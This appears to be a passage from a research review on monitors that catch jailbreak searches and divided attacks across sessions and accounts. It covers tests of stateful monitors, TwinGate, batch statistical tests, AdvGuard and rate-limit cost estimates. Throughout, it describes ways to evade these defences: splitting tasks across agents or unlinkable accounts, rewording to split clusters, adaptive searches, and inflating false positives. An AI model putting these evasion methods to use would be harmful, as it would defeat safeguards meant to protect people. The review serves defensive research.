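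Two things can trigger a review by the judge in step 5. The first is a single request that looks suspicious on its own, but not enough to refuse outright. The second is a cluster in which at least $k$ stored requests score above a minimum and the $k$ highest scores sum to more than a set threshold, so several moderate signals can trigger a review that none would trigger alone. Brown and colleagues instruct the judge to treat the same offensive pattern in several sessions as strong evidence, to give less weight to repetition within one session, and not to refuse just because a prompt mentions vulnerabilities or security testing.

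Using invented numbers, suppose five accounts each send one prompt, the routing threshold is 0.6 and $k$ is 3. The monitor calls the judge if a single score reaches 0.7, or if a cluster's three highest scores are all at least 0.3 and add up to more than 1.2.

| Prompt | Score | Similarity to cluster 1 | Similarity to cluster 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$: List the services running on this server | 0.4 | – | – | Opens cluster 1 |
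| $x_2$: Give me a recipe for lentil soup | 0.0 | 0.05 | – | Opens cluster 2 |
| $x_3$: Check which of these logins still work | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.04 | Joins cluster 1 (total 0.9) |
| $x_4$: What goes well with lentil soup? | 0.0 | 0.06 | 0.85 | Joins cluster 2 |
| $x_5$: Copy the customer table to this address | 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.07 | Joins cluster 1 (total 1.4), judge called |

The fifth prompt scores no higher than the third, but it triggers a review because two other accounts have already sent related prompts. The judge might still allow it, since three colleagues moving their firm's database could have sent the same prompts. The outcome also depends heavily on the embedding. If the similarity of $x_3$ to cluster 1 had been 0.55, $x_3$ would have opened a third cluster, the total in cluster 1 would have reached only 0.9 when $x_5$ arrived, and the judge would not have read any of the prompts.

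### The cost of each request

Brown and colleagues give the cost of handling a request as

$$T_t = O(1) + O\big(M_t\,(d + \log M_t)\big) + q_t C_{\text{judge}}.$$

The first term is the compute used by the standard monitor, which doesn't depend on how much traffic the provider has stored. The second covers comparing an embedding of $d$ numbers with $M_t$ cluster centres and sorting the results. The last is the compute used by the judge, $C_{\text{judge}}$, which is counted only when the monitor calls the judge ($q_t = 1$; otherwise $q_t = 0$).

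Comparing each request with cluster centres saves a lot of computation. If a provider had stored a million transcripts in 10,000 clusters, the monitor would make 10,000 comparisons per request. Searching every transcript would take a million comparisons, and regrouping all the traffic would take around a trillion.

Showing the judge only a few examples may also make it more accurate. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) tested language models on 26 attacks, each spread over several sessions. A model that read the complete log caught 13, while one that judged each session alone caught 14. In six cases the model spotted the attack in a single session but missed it in the full log, where harmless material obscured it. A version that kept only the most telling fragments caught 19. With only 26 attacks, these results suggest, but don't establish, that a short, selective buffer works better.

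### Tests on divided cyberattacks

To test the monitor, Brown and colleagues built an attack in which one model receives a whole hacking exercise and gives other agents pieces of it disguised as ordinary engineering work. The coordinating model, gpt-oss-120b, solved none of the exercises alone, but it solved 37% to 40% with help from GPT-5.2 agents that never received the full task. Compared with attacks that stayed within one conversation, these attacks typically completed at least twice as many actions before a standard monitor caught them.

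The researchers then hid 50 such attacks in harmless traffic, mostly from coding and web-browsing agents, and repeated the test five times with different harmless conversations. The stateful monitor and the standard one both used GPT-4.1 mini. The researchers counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests, and defined the false-positive rate as the share of harmless conversations with at least one refusal.

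| Benign conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Stateful, strict setting | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful, looser setting | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Standard, at the same catch rate | 85.0% | 9.01% |

At a hundred to one, memory caught about 11 more campaigns per hundred with the same number of false alarms, or the same number of campaigns with about half the false alarms. It also caught them sooner. With the looser setting, the slowest detections (the 99th percentile) came after about 25 harmful steps, compared with 37 for a standard monitor that caught 68.3% of campaigns. Response times stayed close to the standard monitor's for about 99% of requests, because only the rest had to wait for the judge.

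The improvement is real, but the false-positive rates are far too high for a service with millions of customers. In a stream of 272 harmful and 27,200 harmless conversations, a rate of 1.47% means that about 400 harmless conversations get a refusal, which is more than the total number of harmful ones. By comparison, Anthropic's production classifiers flag 0.05% of exchanges. Some of this gap is probably due to the test, which used a small model as the judge and a deliberately strict policy that can block legitimate security work. But real attacks are also likely to be much rarer than one conversation in a hundred, and Brown and colleagues found that the advantage of memory shrinks as harmless traffic grows.

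### Jailbreakers who reuse their own work

Over two months, six red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, ran more than 100,000 attacks on successive versions of the monitor. They used 1,159 user identities and could see the suspicion scores and cluster assignments. They found that rewording could split one attack across neighbouring clusters and so delay a review, and that ambiguous examples stayed in memory too long and caused false alarms. Brown and colleagues responded by matching each request to a set of related clusters instead of one, and by keeping only the most suspicious distinct examples for the judge.

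The researchers had designed the monitor for divided cyberattacks, but were surprised to find during the exercise that it also helped to catch ordinary jailbreak attempts, in which someone presents a harmful request as, say, routine code review. The red-teamers kept reusing variants of the same jailbreak in new sessions, even after switching identities, so the judge could compare several versions at once. The monitor flagged requests more often as related activity built up across sessions, while within a single conversation the rate rose early and then levelled off. In 644 sessions the red-teamers tried to deceive the judge with false context, and the monitor caught 528 (82%).

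This may be the paper's most useful result for a provider worried about jailbreak searches, although it is weaker evidence than the controlled tests. Some of the rise across sessions comes from the design, because a fuller buffer triggers more reviews. The red-teamers also worked on a limited set of hacking exercises, which would encourage them to reuse prompts. Automated searches produce variants far more systematically than human red-teamers do, and Sabolić and colleagues later ran such searches against their own version of this monitor.

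### Clio and review after the fact

Anthropic was grouping conversations from different accounts well before this, though not in real time. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a tool that sorts large samples of past conversations by subject. A language model first summarises an aspect of each conversation, such as its topic. The tool then embeds the summaries and groups them with k-means, which divides items into a chosen number of clusters, each around its own average. Another model names the clusters and arranges them in a hierarchy for staff to browse. Processing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, about a twentieth of a cent each.

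Clio found misuse that no single conversation revealed. One large cluster contained requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but an investigation showed that the accounts were working together, and the company removed them. Anthropic's public announcement of the tool, *Clio* (2024), dates the discovery of this spam network to late September 2024. In another case, many accounts used an identical, complex prompt structure to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. A shared jailbreak would leave a similar pattern. Tamkin and colleagues note that several of these networks varied their text enough to evade simple string matching.

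Anthropic used these clusters as leads for human reviewers and took no automatic action on them. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio finds only patterns that recur across many conversations and can miss a single case of extreme misuse. A search of several hundred thousand prompts might well form a visible cluster, but a PAIR run of a few dozen probably would not, and either search could finish before anyone reviewed the clusters. Anthropic renamed the tool Anthropic Insights in August 2026.

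### TwinGate and grouping by purpose

Clio and the monitor of Brown and colleagues both group text that is similar in meaning. This may fail if an attacker divides a prohibited request into questions that have little in common. For example, a script that goes through every folder on a disk is useful for both backups and ransomware. An ordinary embedding places a request for this script near other questions about scripts, not near requests for the other parts of the ransomware.

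Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, trained an encoder to put such fragments together without any account data. They collected about 8,700 harmful requests, had language models split them into harmless-looking pieces, and gave all the pieces of one request the same label. For each harmful piece $i$, training minimises

$$L_i = \log \sum_{j \ne i} e^{z_i \cdot z_j/\theta} \;-\; \frac{1}{\theta\,|P(i)|}\sum_{p \in P(i)} z_i \cdot z_p,$$

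where $z_i$ is the embedding of piece $i$, $P(i)$ is the set of other pieces of the same request, and $\theta$ is a constant. The loss falls when $z_i$ is close to its fellow pieces and far from everything else in the training batch. Harmless queries appear only in the first term, so training pushes them away from the harmful pieces but never pulls them towards each other.

TwinGate pairs this trained encoder with an ordinary one that Sun and colleagues left unchanged. When a query arrives, TwinGate first uses the ordinary encoder to check whether it nearly repeats an earlier query. If it does, TwinGate reuses the earlier verdict, so that a popular question isn't blocked just because many people ask it. Otherwise, TwinGate uses the trained encoder to find the earlier query closest in purpose, and blocks the new query if the similarity exceeds a threshold, even if the earlier one was never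 flagged. This rule depends on the trained encoder keeping harmless queries well apart.

For 77% of harmful requests that were not in its training data, TwinGate blocked at least one piece, while wrongly blocking fewer than 0.2% of harmless queries. The first block came at the 2.65th piece on average, so the attacker typically got one or two answers first. Requiring two similar earlier queries instead of one lowered the catch rate to 73%, and requiring three lowered it to 51%.

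Sun and colleagues also tested TwinGate against a live attacker that kept trying new ways to split a request. The attacker succeeded about 99% of the time with no defence and 9% with TwinGate, and adaptive versions reached at most 18%. More attempts did not help, because every failure went into the store and made later pieces easier to match. The same effect may also help against jailbreak searches, which leave a long record of failures too.

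Brown and colleagues found that ordinary embeddings could recover the link between the parts of an attack, but Sun and colleagues got much worse results when they replaced their trained encoder with a general-purpose one of nearly a billion parameters. The results probably differ because the inputs do. Brown and colleagues embed long agent transcripts, in which parts of one attack tend to mention the same files and servers. TwinGate handles short, separate questions that lack these clues.

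TwinGate is fast because it doesn't use a language model as a judge. On four graphics processors (GPUs) it handled over 1,700 queries a second, compared with about 200 for defences built on larger language models. One GPU can hold about six million past queries, which is roughly an hour of traffic at full speed. Merging similar entries extends that period, and detection suffered noticeably only when the store was down to about 15% of the test traffic. The results are less reassuring because Sun and colleagues removed repeated and near-identical queries from the test data. The harmless traffic included ordinary tasks split into pieces, but nothing like a class of students all asking about the same homework.

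### Statistical tests on whole batches

A provider can also use a two-sample test to check whether a batch of traffic as a whole differs from normal traffic, without first deciding which prompts belong together. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, applies such a test to a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes a prompt. The paper responds to the call by Davies and colleagues for batch-level monitoring. The test needs an attack-free reference batch, and it returns a score for the new batch and the activation features that set it apart. On a set of jailbreaks for Llama 3, it detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests did.

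Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, give detection rates for a simpler test of this type, which uses embeddings of the queries instead of activations. Their target was model extraction. They measured the difference between a reference batch $X$ and a new batch $Y$ as

$$\text{MMD}^2(X, Y) = \overline{k(x, x')} + \overline{k(y, y')} - 2\,\overline{k(x, y)},$$

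where $k$ measures the similarity of two embeddings and each bar stands for an average over pairs. If both batches come from the same kind of traffic, queries are as similar across the batches as within them, and the result is close to zero. To set the alarm threshold, Liu and colleagues repeatedly compared harmless batches with each other.

With 1,500 queries per batch, the test detected 59.0% of batches in which attack queries made up 5% of the traffic, 93.7% at 10%, and all of them at 25% or more. It raised a false alarm on 0.3% of harmless batches. An alarm applies to the whole batch, so at a 5% share the provider would still have to find the 75 attack queries among the 1,500 before blocking anything.

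Khilar ran the same kind of test as Liu and colleagues on successive weeks of real chat messages. The threshold was meant to give false alarms in 1% of weeks but gave them in 11.6%. Liu and colleagues had drawn their reference and test queries from the same pool, whereas real users change what they ask about from week to week. Khilar's own detector handled these changes better. It caught simple copying campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks with about 2% false alarms, but the attacker controlled at least 14% of the accounts in those tests. When the attacker controlled 2.5% or less, none of Khilar's detectors both kept false alarms near the intended rate and reliably caught campaigns.

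A jailbreak search would usually be a much smaller share than that. If a provider received 100 million queries a day, a search that made 660,000 queries in one day would be less than 0.7% of the traffic. The provider might do better to test only the queries that its safety classifier has flagged. At Anthropic's rate of 0.05%, ordinary traffic would produce about 50,000 flags that day. A search that drew 66,000 flags, as assumed earlier, would therefore make up more than half of the flagged queries.

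## Do cross-account monitors stop jailbreak searches?

A cross-account monitor can stop the best-known jailbreak searches if attackers run them unchanged, but it does far worse against attackers who redesign the search to evade it. Sabolić and colleagues reported both findings in November 2026, in the first direct test. Until then, the main evidence was that Brown and colleagues had used a monitor they built for a different purpose to catch human red-teamers reusing their own jailbreaks.

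### The test

Sabolić and colleagues built their own version of that monitor. First, a query classifier judges each query alone, using a general-purpose model, GPT-5.6 Luna, instructed to answer only "block" or "allow". This classifier by itself was the stateless defence in the comparison. The monitor also places every query in a cluster of similar ones. Once a cluster holds five different queries, a second model, GPT-5.6 Terra, reads up to eight of them, starting with any that the query classifier blocked, and decides whether the group is an attack.

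The new monitor differs from Brown and colleagues' original in two ways that affect the results. The original calls its judge only when requests look suspicious, and the judge then rules on the newest request. In the new version, a cluster's size alone triggers a review, and a "block" verdict is permanent, so the monitor rejects every later query that joins the cluster, whoever sends it.

The attacks targeted 35 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, including requests for ransomware, phishing emails and bomb threats. Davies and colleagues had used five of them to develop Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the UK AI Security Institute's search. The other 30 came from the fifth of HarmBench that was hardest for this search. An attack succeeded if the defence let through a query containing the harmful request in its original wording. No model answered the queries, so a success means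 only that the attacker got past the filter. A real attacker would also need the model to comply and give a useful answer.

The only feedback PAIR and Boundary Point Jailbreaking received was whether each query was blocked. The original version of PAIR used the target's full replies and stopped at 90 queries. The new version could send up to 9,600 per harmful request, and Boundary Point Jailbreaking up to 250,000. The researchers also ran a simpler attack that generated up to 4,800 separate prompts without revising any.

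| Unmodified attack | Maximum queries per request | Success, stateless classifier | Success, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Point Jailbreaking | 250,000 | 77% | 0% |
| PAIR | 9,600 | 80% | 9% |
| Prompts without revision | 4,800 | 60% | 11% |

With 35 requests, 9% is three successes and 11% is four. Even the 0% is somewhat uncertain, because a search with a true success rate of 8% would still fail on all 35 about one time in twenty.

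### Why the searches failed

Let $F(x_t, S_{t-1})$ be 1 if query $x_t$ falls into a cluster that the monitor has already blocked, and 0 otherwise. The monitor's verdict is then

$$C_s(x_t, S_{t-1}) = \max\big(C(x_t),\ F(x_t, S_{t-1})\big),$$

where $C(x_t)$ is the query classifier's own verdict. Inside a blocked cluster $F$ is always 1, so every query gets a block whatever $C$ would have returned, and the search learns nothing.

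For every request, the monitor blocked Boundary Point Jailbreaking's clusters within a few queries, so the rest of the attack's 250,000-query budget was almost useless.

Lost feedback is only part of the explanation, because the monitor also cut the success rate of an attack that never used the replies to revise its prompts, from 60% to 11%. The monitor must have blocked prompts that the query classifier alone would have let through, because they resembled earlier ones in a blocked cluster. PAIR did 20 percentage points better than this simpler attack against the stateless classifier, although part of that gap may come from having twice as many queries. It did no better than the simpler attack against the monitor, as expected if the monitor had made revising prompts useless.

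Most of the 35 requests were hard, which favours the monitor because a longer search produces more similar queries to group. Sabolić and colleagues therefore repeated the test with ten easier requests. Boundary Point Jailbreaking got all ten past the stateless classifier within about 12,000 queries but none past the monitor within 30,000. The monitor had blocked each attack's cluster within its first five queries, so the result doesn't seem to depend on a long search. It also doesn't depend much on which model serves as the query classifier. With each of three other models in that role, PAIR succeeded on one or two of 15 requests (7% to 13%).

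### A caveat about the comparison

The monitor blocked 3.5% of harmless queries, compared with 0.35% for the stateless classifier. A stateless classifier strict enough to block 3.5% would presumably stop more attacks too. Brown and colleagues compared their monitor with a standard one at the same false-positive rate, which separates the benefit of memory from the benefit of being stricter. The new paper gives no such comparison, so a stricter stateless classifier might have achieved some of the drop in PAIR's success rate from 80% to 9%.

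After tuning PAIR's instructions and settings, Sabolić and colleagues raised its success rate against the monitor from 9% to about 26%, and to 49% with ten times as many queries. They then rewrote the instructions of the query classifier, the stateless part of the defence, and the tuned PAIR's success rate fell to 0% on 15 requests, with no increase in false positives. The original instructions could evidently be improved a lot, so the 80% success rate against the query classifier may be due more to those instructions than to the limits of stateless classifiers in general.

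The result for Boundary Point Jailbreaking is stronger evidence that memory helps, because this search had already beaten Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers but failed against the monitor, whose query classifier was much simpler.

### What the monitor has to get right

According to Sabolić and colleagues, a monitor of this kind must group the attack's queries together, judge the group correctly, and avoid blocking too many honest users. Failing at any one of these may make the monitor useless.

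The researchers set the similarity threshold for sharing a cluster at 0.6, where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. A lower threshold put more harmless queries into large clusters that the judge then blocked, and a higher one split an attack across many small clusters. No threshold avoided both problems. Because the embedding itself might be the weak point, they also built a second monitor, modelled on Anthropic's Clio, that compares queries by their text, by a model-written summary of what the user wants, and by the internal activations of a safety classifier. A query joins a cluster if it is close enough on any one of these. The second monitor also stopped unmodified Boundary Point Jailbreaking completely.

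However, adaptive attackers reached success rates of up to 100% against the first monitor and 94% against the second. Keeping the monitor's exact settings secret gave little protection. Attackers had similar success against image detectors in 2023.

Judging a cluster is a rarer event than judging a query, so a provider could afford a better model for it than for the query classifier. The number of reviews is also easy to control. When the researchers varied the minimum cluster size from 2 to 20, larger minimums led to far fewer reviews, while the false-positive rate hardly changed. If the judge allows a cluster, the monitor has it reviewed again once the number of different queries has grown from $n$ to

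$$\max(n + 5,\ 2n + 1).$$

A cluster first reviewed at 5 queries is reviewed again at 11, 23, 47 and 95. Even a very large cluster needs only a handful of reviews, which keeps costs down.

Under this schedule, later reviews can correct mistakes in an attacker's favour, but mistakes against honest users accumulate, because the judge can change an "allow" to a "block" but never reviews a "block". Suppose the judge wrongly blocks a harmless cluster 1% of the time, independently at each review. By the time the cluster reaches 95 queries it has had five reviews, and the chance that the judge has blocked it is $1 - 0.99^5$, or about 4.9%. After a block, everyone who asks about that subject gets a refusal. Popular subjects would be at the greatest risk, because they form the largest clusters and get the most reviews. Letting blocks expire, or reviewing them a second time, might reduce the problem,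 but it would also give an attacker another chance.

### How solid the 3.5% is

The harmless traffic came from public collections of real chatbot conversations. Sabolić and colleagues started with 803,108 opening messages and removed those already labelled toxic in the collections. Two language models checked the rest, and a third settled the 2.3% of cases where their results differed. A final model kept only clearly harmless prompts, which left 560,144. To measure false positives, the researchers first sent the monitor 20,000 harmless queries to establish some clusters, then mixed attack queries into further harmless traffic.

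The researchers cleaned the data by removing about 30% of the original messages, including those with mild profanity, role-play set-ups and old jailbreak templates, so that any block would clearly be a mistake. But real customers often send borderline prompts, which a monitor is most likely to misjudge. The researchers therefore call their false-positive rates a lower bound on what a deployed monitor would produce.

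An attacker can also raise the false positive rate on purpose. The researchers raised it by 5.2 percentage points with 250 queries, or 0.1% of all traffic. A provider that blocked that many honest users might have to switch the monitor off, so false positives are also a security problem.

However, the 3.5% rate comes from a first attempt, and the researchers did little to reduce it. They suggest that better instructions for the judge would help. TwinGate, the trained detector from Sun and colleagues, kept its rate below 0.2%, although its test was too different for the two rates to be directly comparable. Still, a cross-account monitor could probably do better than 3.5%.

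### How far the result reaches

The success rates come from runs with no harmless traffic. On a real service with 100 million queries a day, a PAIR run of 9,600 queries would be outnumbered about 10,000 to one. Brown and colleagues found that their monitor's advantage narrowed as harmless traffic grew. The new monitor may be less affected because it shows the judge blocked queries first, so harmless queries that end up in an attacker's cluster shouldn't easily hide the attack. In a separate, mildly reassuring test, the attack formed about the same number of clusters whether harmless queries outnumbered its own by five to one or fifty to one, and the false-positive rate stayed around 4%. Nobody has yet measured success rates at ratios close to those a large provider would face.

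The main defence used only general-purpose models following written instructions. Anthropic trains its classifiers specifically for the task, and these are much harder to get past. A stronger query classifier would block more of the early attempts, which would give the judge clearer evidence about the cluster. The combination could therefore do better than either part, but the judge might then be the easiest part to attack.

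The monitor also had only the text of the queries, with no account data, and nobody lost an account for sending thousands of prohibited requests. A real provider could use account data, so in this respect the test was harder on the defender than real use would be.

The choice of harmful requests also matters. Only one of the 35 concerned chemistry or biology, although the strongest deployed classifiers mainly guard against biological misuse. A monitor might work better on biological requests, because fewer honest users ask about dangerous pathogens than about, say, database security, or it might block a large share of the biologists who do ask about them.

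Sabolić and colleagues did not test a deployed system. According to the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI both developed measures specifically against Boundary Point Jailbreaking after the institute showed them its results, but it gives no details, so it isn't clear whether either company now groups queries across accounts. Sabolić and colleagues also don't report the delay, storage or other overhead of running their monitor. Three of them had helped to invent Boundary Point Jailbreaking, so they likely ran the search properly, but this also means that the first test of batch-level monitoring comes partly from the people who recommended it. No other group appears to have published a replication or a reply yet.

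### Other ways to judge a group or mislead a search

In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained a detector called AdvGuard to recognise attempts to extract a system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives a model. Attackers often reword one question many times to do this, much as they do in a jailbreak search.

AdvGuard first checks each query alone with a small trained classifier. If the query passes, AdvGuard links it to the most similar earlier query, provided the two are similar enough. Over time the links form networks. When the total similarity in a network is unusually high, a graph neural network, which is a model trained on the structure of networks, classifies whether the pattern of links looks like an attack. This last step classifies how one query led to another, whereas the monitor of Sabolić and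 colleagues has a language model read the queries.

In mixed traffic, AdvGuard caught between 91% and 100% of attacks, with a false-positive rate of at most 3.4%. It also did well on types of attack absent from its training data. When Nayan and colleagues tested it against two attacks that revise their queries in response to the model's replies, at most 1% of attempts recovered the system prompt exactly, though neither attack was originally designed to get round AdvGuard. AdvGuard also works within one session and assumes that the attacker doesn't spread queries over several accounts, so these results don't test the hardest part of cross-account monitoring. Even on this easier task, its highest false-positive rate was about the same as the untrained monitor's 3.5%, so training the judge may not be enough to solve the problem of false positives.

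A defence can also give the search false information instead of none. *Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* (2025) describes a defence that answers a detected attack with a fake success, a reply that looks like a jailbreak but contains nothing harmful. An automated search may then stop early or keep developing a prompt that doesn't work. Unlike with a block, the attacker can't immediately tell that anything has gone wrong, though an attacker who knows about the defence can check whether an answer is genuine. The defence cut attack success by up to 94%, the best result over many combinations of models and attacks, and did not make the protected model worse at following ordinary instructions.

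### When the text can't link the accounts

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines what any monitor can do if an attacker uses unlinkable accounts, which the provider cannot connect to each other. It studies prohibited tasks that the attacker splits into harmless-looking requests.

In their central argument, they compare two cases. In the first, one attacker controls three accounts and combines the answers into something dangerous. In the second, the accounts belong to three strangers who happened to ask the same questions. If the provider receives identical text at identical times from equally unfamiliar accounts, any monitor must treat the two cases alike, either letting the attacker through or blocking the strangers. More computing power or a better language model would not help it distinguish them.

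The provider can be stricter with new accounts without blocking many honest requests if honest users mostly return with accounts it recognises and attack requests come from new ones. This works only if the attacker gets one attempt. The paper proves that if the attacker can retry and learn from the provider's decisions, the attack's success rate approaches 100% as the number of retries grows, for any fixed low limit on wrongly blocked requests.

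The experiments used 91 tasks that models refuse when asked directly, along with 11,393 honest requests for the same pieces of work. The researchers allowed a defence to block at most 1% of these honest requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. None of the ten defences they tried stopped the attacks within those limits. In one comparison, an attacker who followed a fixed plan succeeded 47.2% of the time, while one who learned from the allow-or-block decisions succeeded 99.4% of the time. The monitor of Sabolić and colleagues, at 3.5%, would have been at seven times the 0.5% limit for unrelated traffic.

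The proof doesn't directly apply to jailbreak searches. It relies on each request being one that honest people also make, whereas each query in a search typically contains a prohibited request or a disguised version of one. This difference probably explains why a monitor with no account data could stop the unmodified searches.

An adaptive attacker removes much of that advantage, and the provider then needs evidence beyond the text. The paper on unlinkable accounts suggests linking accounts to people more reliably, making new accounts costly, and controlling what users can do with the answers. The first two would also make a jailbreak search more expensive, even if the monitor failed to link the attacker's queries.

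## How much do rate limits and account bans raise the cost of a search?

At the levels large providers publish, rate limits would slow a search of several hundred thousand queries by hours or days. Account bans could cost the attacker far more, because every banned account has to be replaced. Debenedetti and colleagues gave a formula for comparing the two:

$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}}\, c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}}\, c_{\text{flagged}}.$$

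$Q_{\text{total}}$ is the number of queries the attacker sends, and $c_0$ is the base cost of sending one, such as the provider's fee. $Q_{\text{flagged}}$ is the number of flagged queries, and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the extra cost of each flag. A flag may bring the attacker closer to losing an account.

To estimate how much more a flagged query costs an attacker than an unflagged one, they looked at the published rules of two social networks. Facebook restricted an account for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, but let users upload 1,000 photos to a single album. Twitter allowed 2,400 posts a day. From these limits they guessed that a flagged query costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much. The ratio may be lower for a language model, where ordinary queries cost money too.

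In six attacks on an ImageNet classifier, between 50% and 84% of the queries received the label that the attacker was trying to avoid, which is equivalent to being flagged by a content filter. The Boundary Attack drew 3,843 of these flags in 4,555 queries. We would expect an efficient search to have about half of its queries flagged, because a yes-or-no answer gives the most information when both answers are equally likely.

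Attackers can also reduce the number of flagged queries by making more unflagged ones. In a test on a commercial detector of sexual images, an attack that did this needed 311 queries instead of 225, but received 79 flags instead of 172. If a platform restricted accounts after seven flags, as Facebook did, the attacker would need 12 accounts instead of 25.

### 660,000 queries under current rate limits

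The UK AI Security Institute's search against Claude Sonnet 4.5's classifiers took about 660,000 queries. If a provider allowed each account 50 queries a minute, one account would need about nine days to make that many, and 100 accounts working in parallel would need just over two hours.

The figure of 50 is an assumption, and current limits are much higher. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists standard limits of 4,000, 10,000 or 13,000 requests a minute for Claude Fable 5.2, depending on the customer's usage tier. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000. Google Cloud had a system limit of 30,000 requests a minute for each model in each region, with no separate request limits for each tier.

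Providers also limit the number of tokens (word fragments) a customer can use, and a customer who sends long prompts may reach that limit first. The figures in the last column of the table are for prompts of 1,000 input tokens each, with replies too short to matter.

| Limit | Requests a minute | Time for 660,000 queries, request limit only | Time with 1,000-token prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed limit | 50 | 9.2 days | 9.2 days |
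| Claude Fable 5.2, lowest standard tier | 4,000 | 2 h 45 min | 22 h |
| Claude Fable 5.2, highest standard tier | 13,000 | 51 min | 2 h 45 min |
| GPT-6 Astra, lowest paid tier | 5,000 | 2 h 12 min | 11 h |
| GPT-6 Astra, highest paid tier | 15,000 | 44 min | 44 min |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash on Google Cloud, Tier 3 | 30,000 | 22 min | 1 h 6 min |

So if the provider only enforced its rate limits, a single account could finish the search within a day on any of these services. To make the search last a month, the provider would have to limit each account to about 15 queries a minute, which would be too few for many businesses. Even with that limit, an attacker with 100 accounts would finish in about seven hours.

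The table makes the search look faster than it would be in practice. Providers also limit how quickly traffic can grow. OpenAI advises customers who have reached a million input tokens a minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. An attacker who started at that level and followed this advice would need about two hours on the highest tier, instead of 44 minutes. The search may also be slower than the limits allow, because later queries depend on earlier answers. If the attacker had to wait one second for each reply before sending the next query, 660,000 queries would take 7.6 days under any of the published limits.

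Spending caps could be a tighter restriction. Anthropic's three standard tiers have monthly caps of $500, $1,000 and $200,000. The institute's run cost $330, which is under the lowest cap, but longer prompts or a more expensive model could push the cost above it. OpenAI's *Compare models* lists the company's most capable model at $8 per million input tokens, so 660,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens would cost $5,280. With a cap of $500 a month, the attacker would need eleven months or eleven accounts.

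New customers may face lower limits than those in the table. Anthropic says that it may start organisations with little history in an "Evaluation" tier, partly to prevent fraud and abuse, and that their limits rise as they build up a record. OpenAI moves customers to higher tiers as they buy more credit.

These limits apply to a whole organisation or project, not to each person who uses its software. Google also sets limits per project, not per access key, so creating more keys within a project doesn't increase the limit. But an attacker could send queries through another company's app, which may have thousands of users under one limit. OpenAI therefore recommends that developers set daily, weekly or monthly limits for their own users and consider manually reviewing anyone who exceeds them.

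### How many accounts the search would use up

Now suppose the classifier flags half the queries and the provider bans each account at its tenth flag. The search would trigger 330,000 flags and use up 33,000 accounts. Each account would last about 20 queries, so it would never reach even the limit of 50 queries a minute.

Both numbers are assumptions. The 50% comes from image attacks, and the ten flags from the kind of rule that social networks publish. The institute's tests involved no bans and gave no flag rate, so they don't settle either number. The result depends heavily on both:

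| Share of queries flagged | Total flags | Accounts used, ban at 10 flags | Ban at 100 flags | Ban at 1,000 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6,600 | 660 | 66 | 7 |
| 10% | 66,000 | 6,600 | 660 | 66 |
| 50% | 330,000 | 33,000 | 3,300 | 330 |

If a new account costs the attacker $A$ and survives $b$ flags, each flag costs $A/b$, and the formula becomes

$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}}\, c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}}\, \frac{A}{b}.$$

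If a search cost $330 in query fees, as the institute's did, and drew 330,000 flags, banning each account at ten flags would use up 33,000 accounts. At $1 each, those accounts would add $33,000, a hundred times the query fees. Even at two cents each, they would cost more than the queries.

A rule that bans every account at its tenth flag would probably be too strict, though. At Anthropic's published rate of one flag in 2,000 exchanges, an honest customer would reach ten flags after about 20,000 queries, which takes five minutes at 4,000 requests a minute. A provider would do better to look at flags as a share of an account's traffic. Ten flags in 20 queries is overwhelming evidence that an account is unusual, although the user could be a biologist at work rather than an attacker.

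Obtaining 33,000 accounts may also be feasible. Khilar cites Anthropic's figure of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts used to copy its models. The people behind those accounts presumably expected to recover their costs, and a universal jailbreak might be valuable enough to justify a similar investment.

Bans do much less against short searches than long ones. PAIR needed about 24 queries on average for each success against GPT-4. If the provider banned each account after ten flagged queries, the attacker would lose only two accounts per success, even if the classifier flagged every query. A full Best-of-N run of 10,000 queries would use up 500 accounts if the classifier flagged half of them.

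### The 2019 estimates for an attacker with one account

An attacker who can't easily replace accounts might try to avoid detection. Chen and colleagues estimated what this would take against their 2019 detector, which flags an image that is too similar to the account's earlier ones. They generously assumed that the attacker knows in advance which queries the detector would flag, and can hold each one back until the account's older queries have dropped out of the history.

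Their most successful attack triggered an average of 97 detections. If the provider keeps every query for $t$ hours, avoiding $d$ detections takes about $dt$ hours. With a history of 100 hours, that is

$$97 \times 100 = 9{,}700 \text{ hours},$$

or more than 13 months for one adversarial example.

The provider could instead keep the latest $N$ queries, however old they are. Waiting then doesn't help the attacker, because only new queries push out the old ones. With a history of 10,000 queries, the attacker needs about $97 \times 10{,}000 = 970{,}000$ queries. Google charged $1.50 per thousand image recognition queries at the time, so the attack would have cost about $1,500, compared with about $20 without the detector.

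The provider's costs are tiny by comparison. Chen and colleagues calculated that storing 100 hours of embeddings would cost at most $0.14 a month per customer, and that storing 10,000 queries would cost less than a tenth of a cent.

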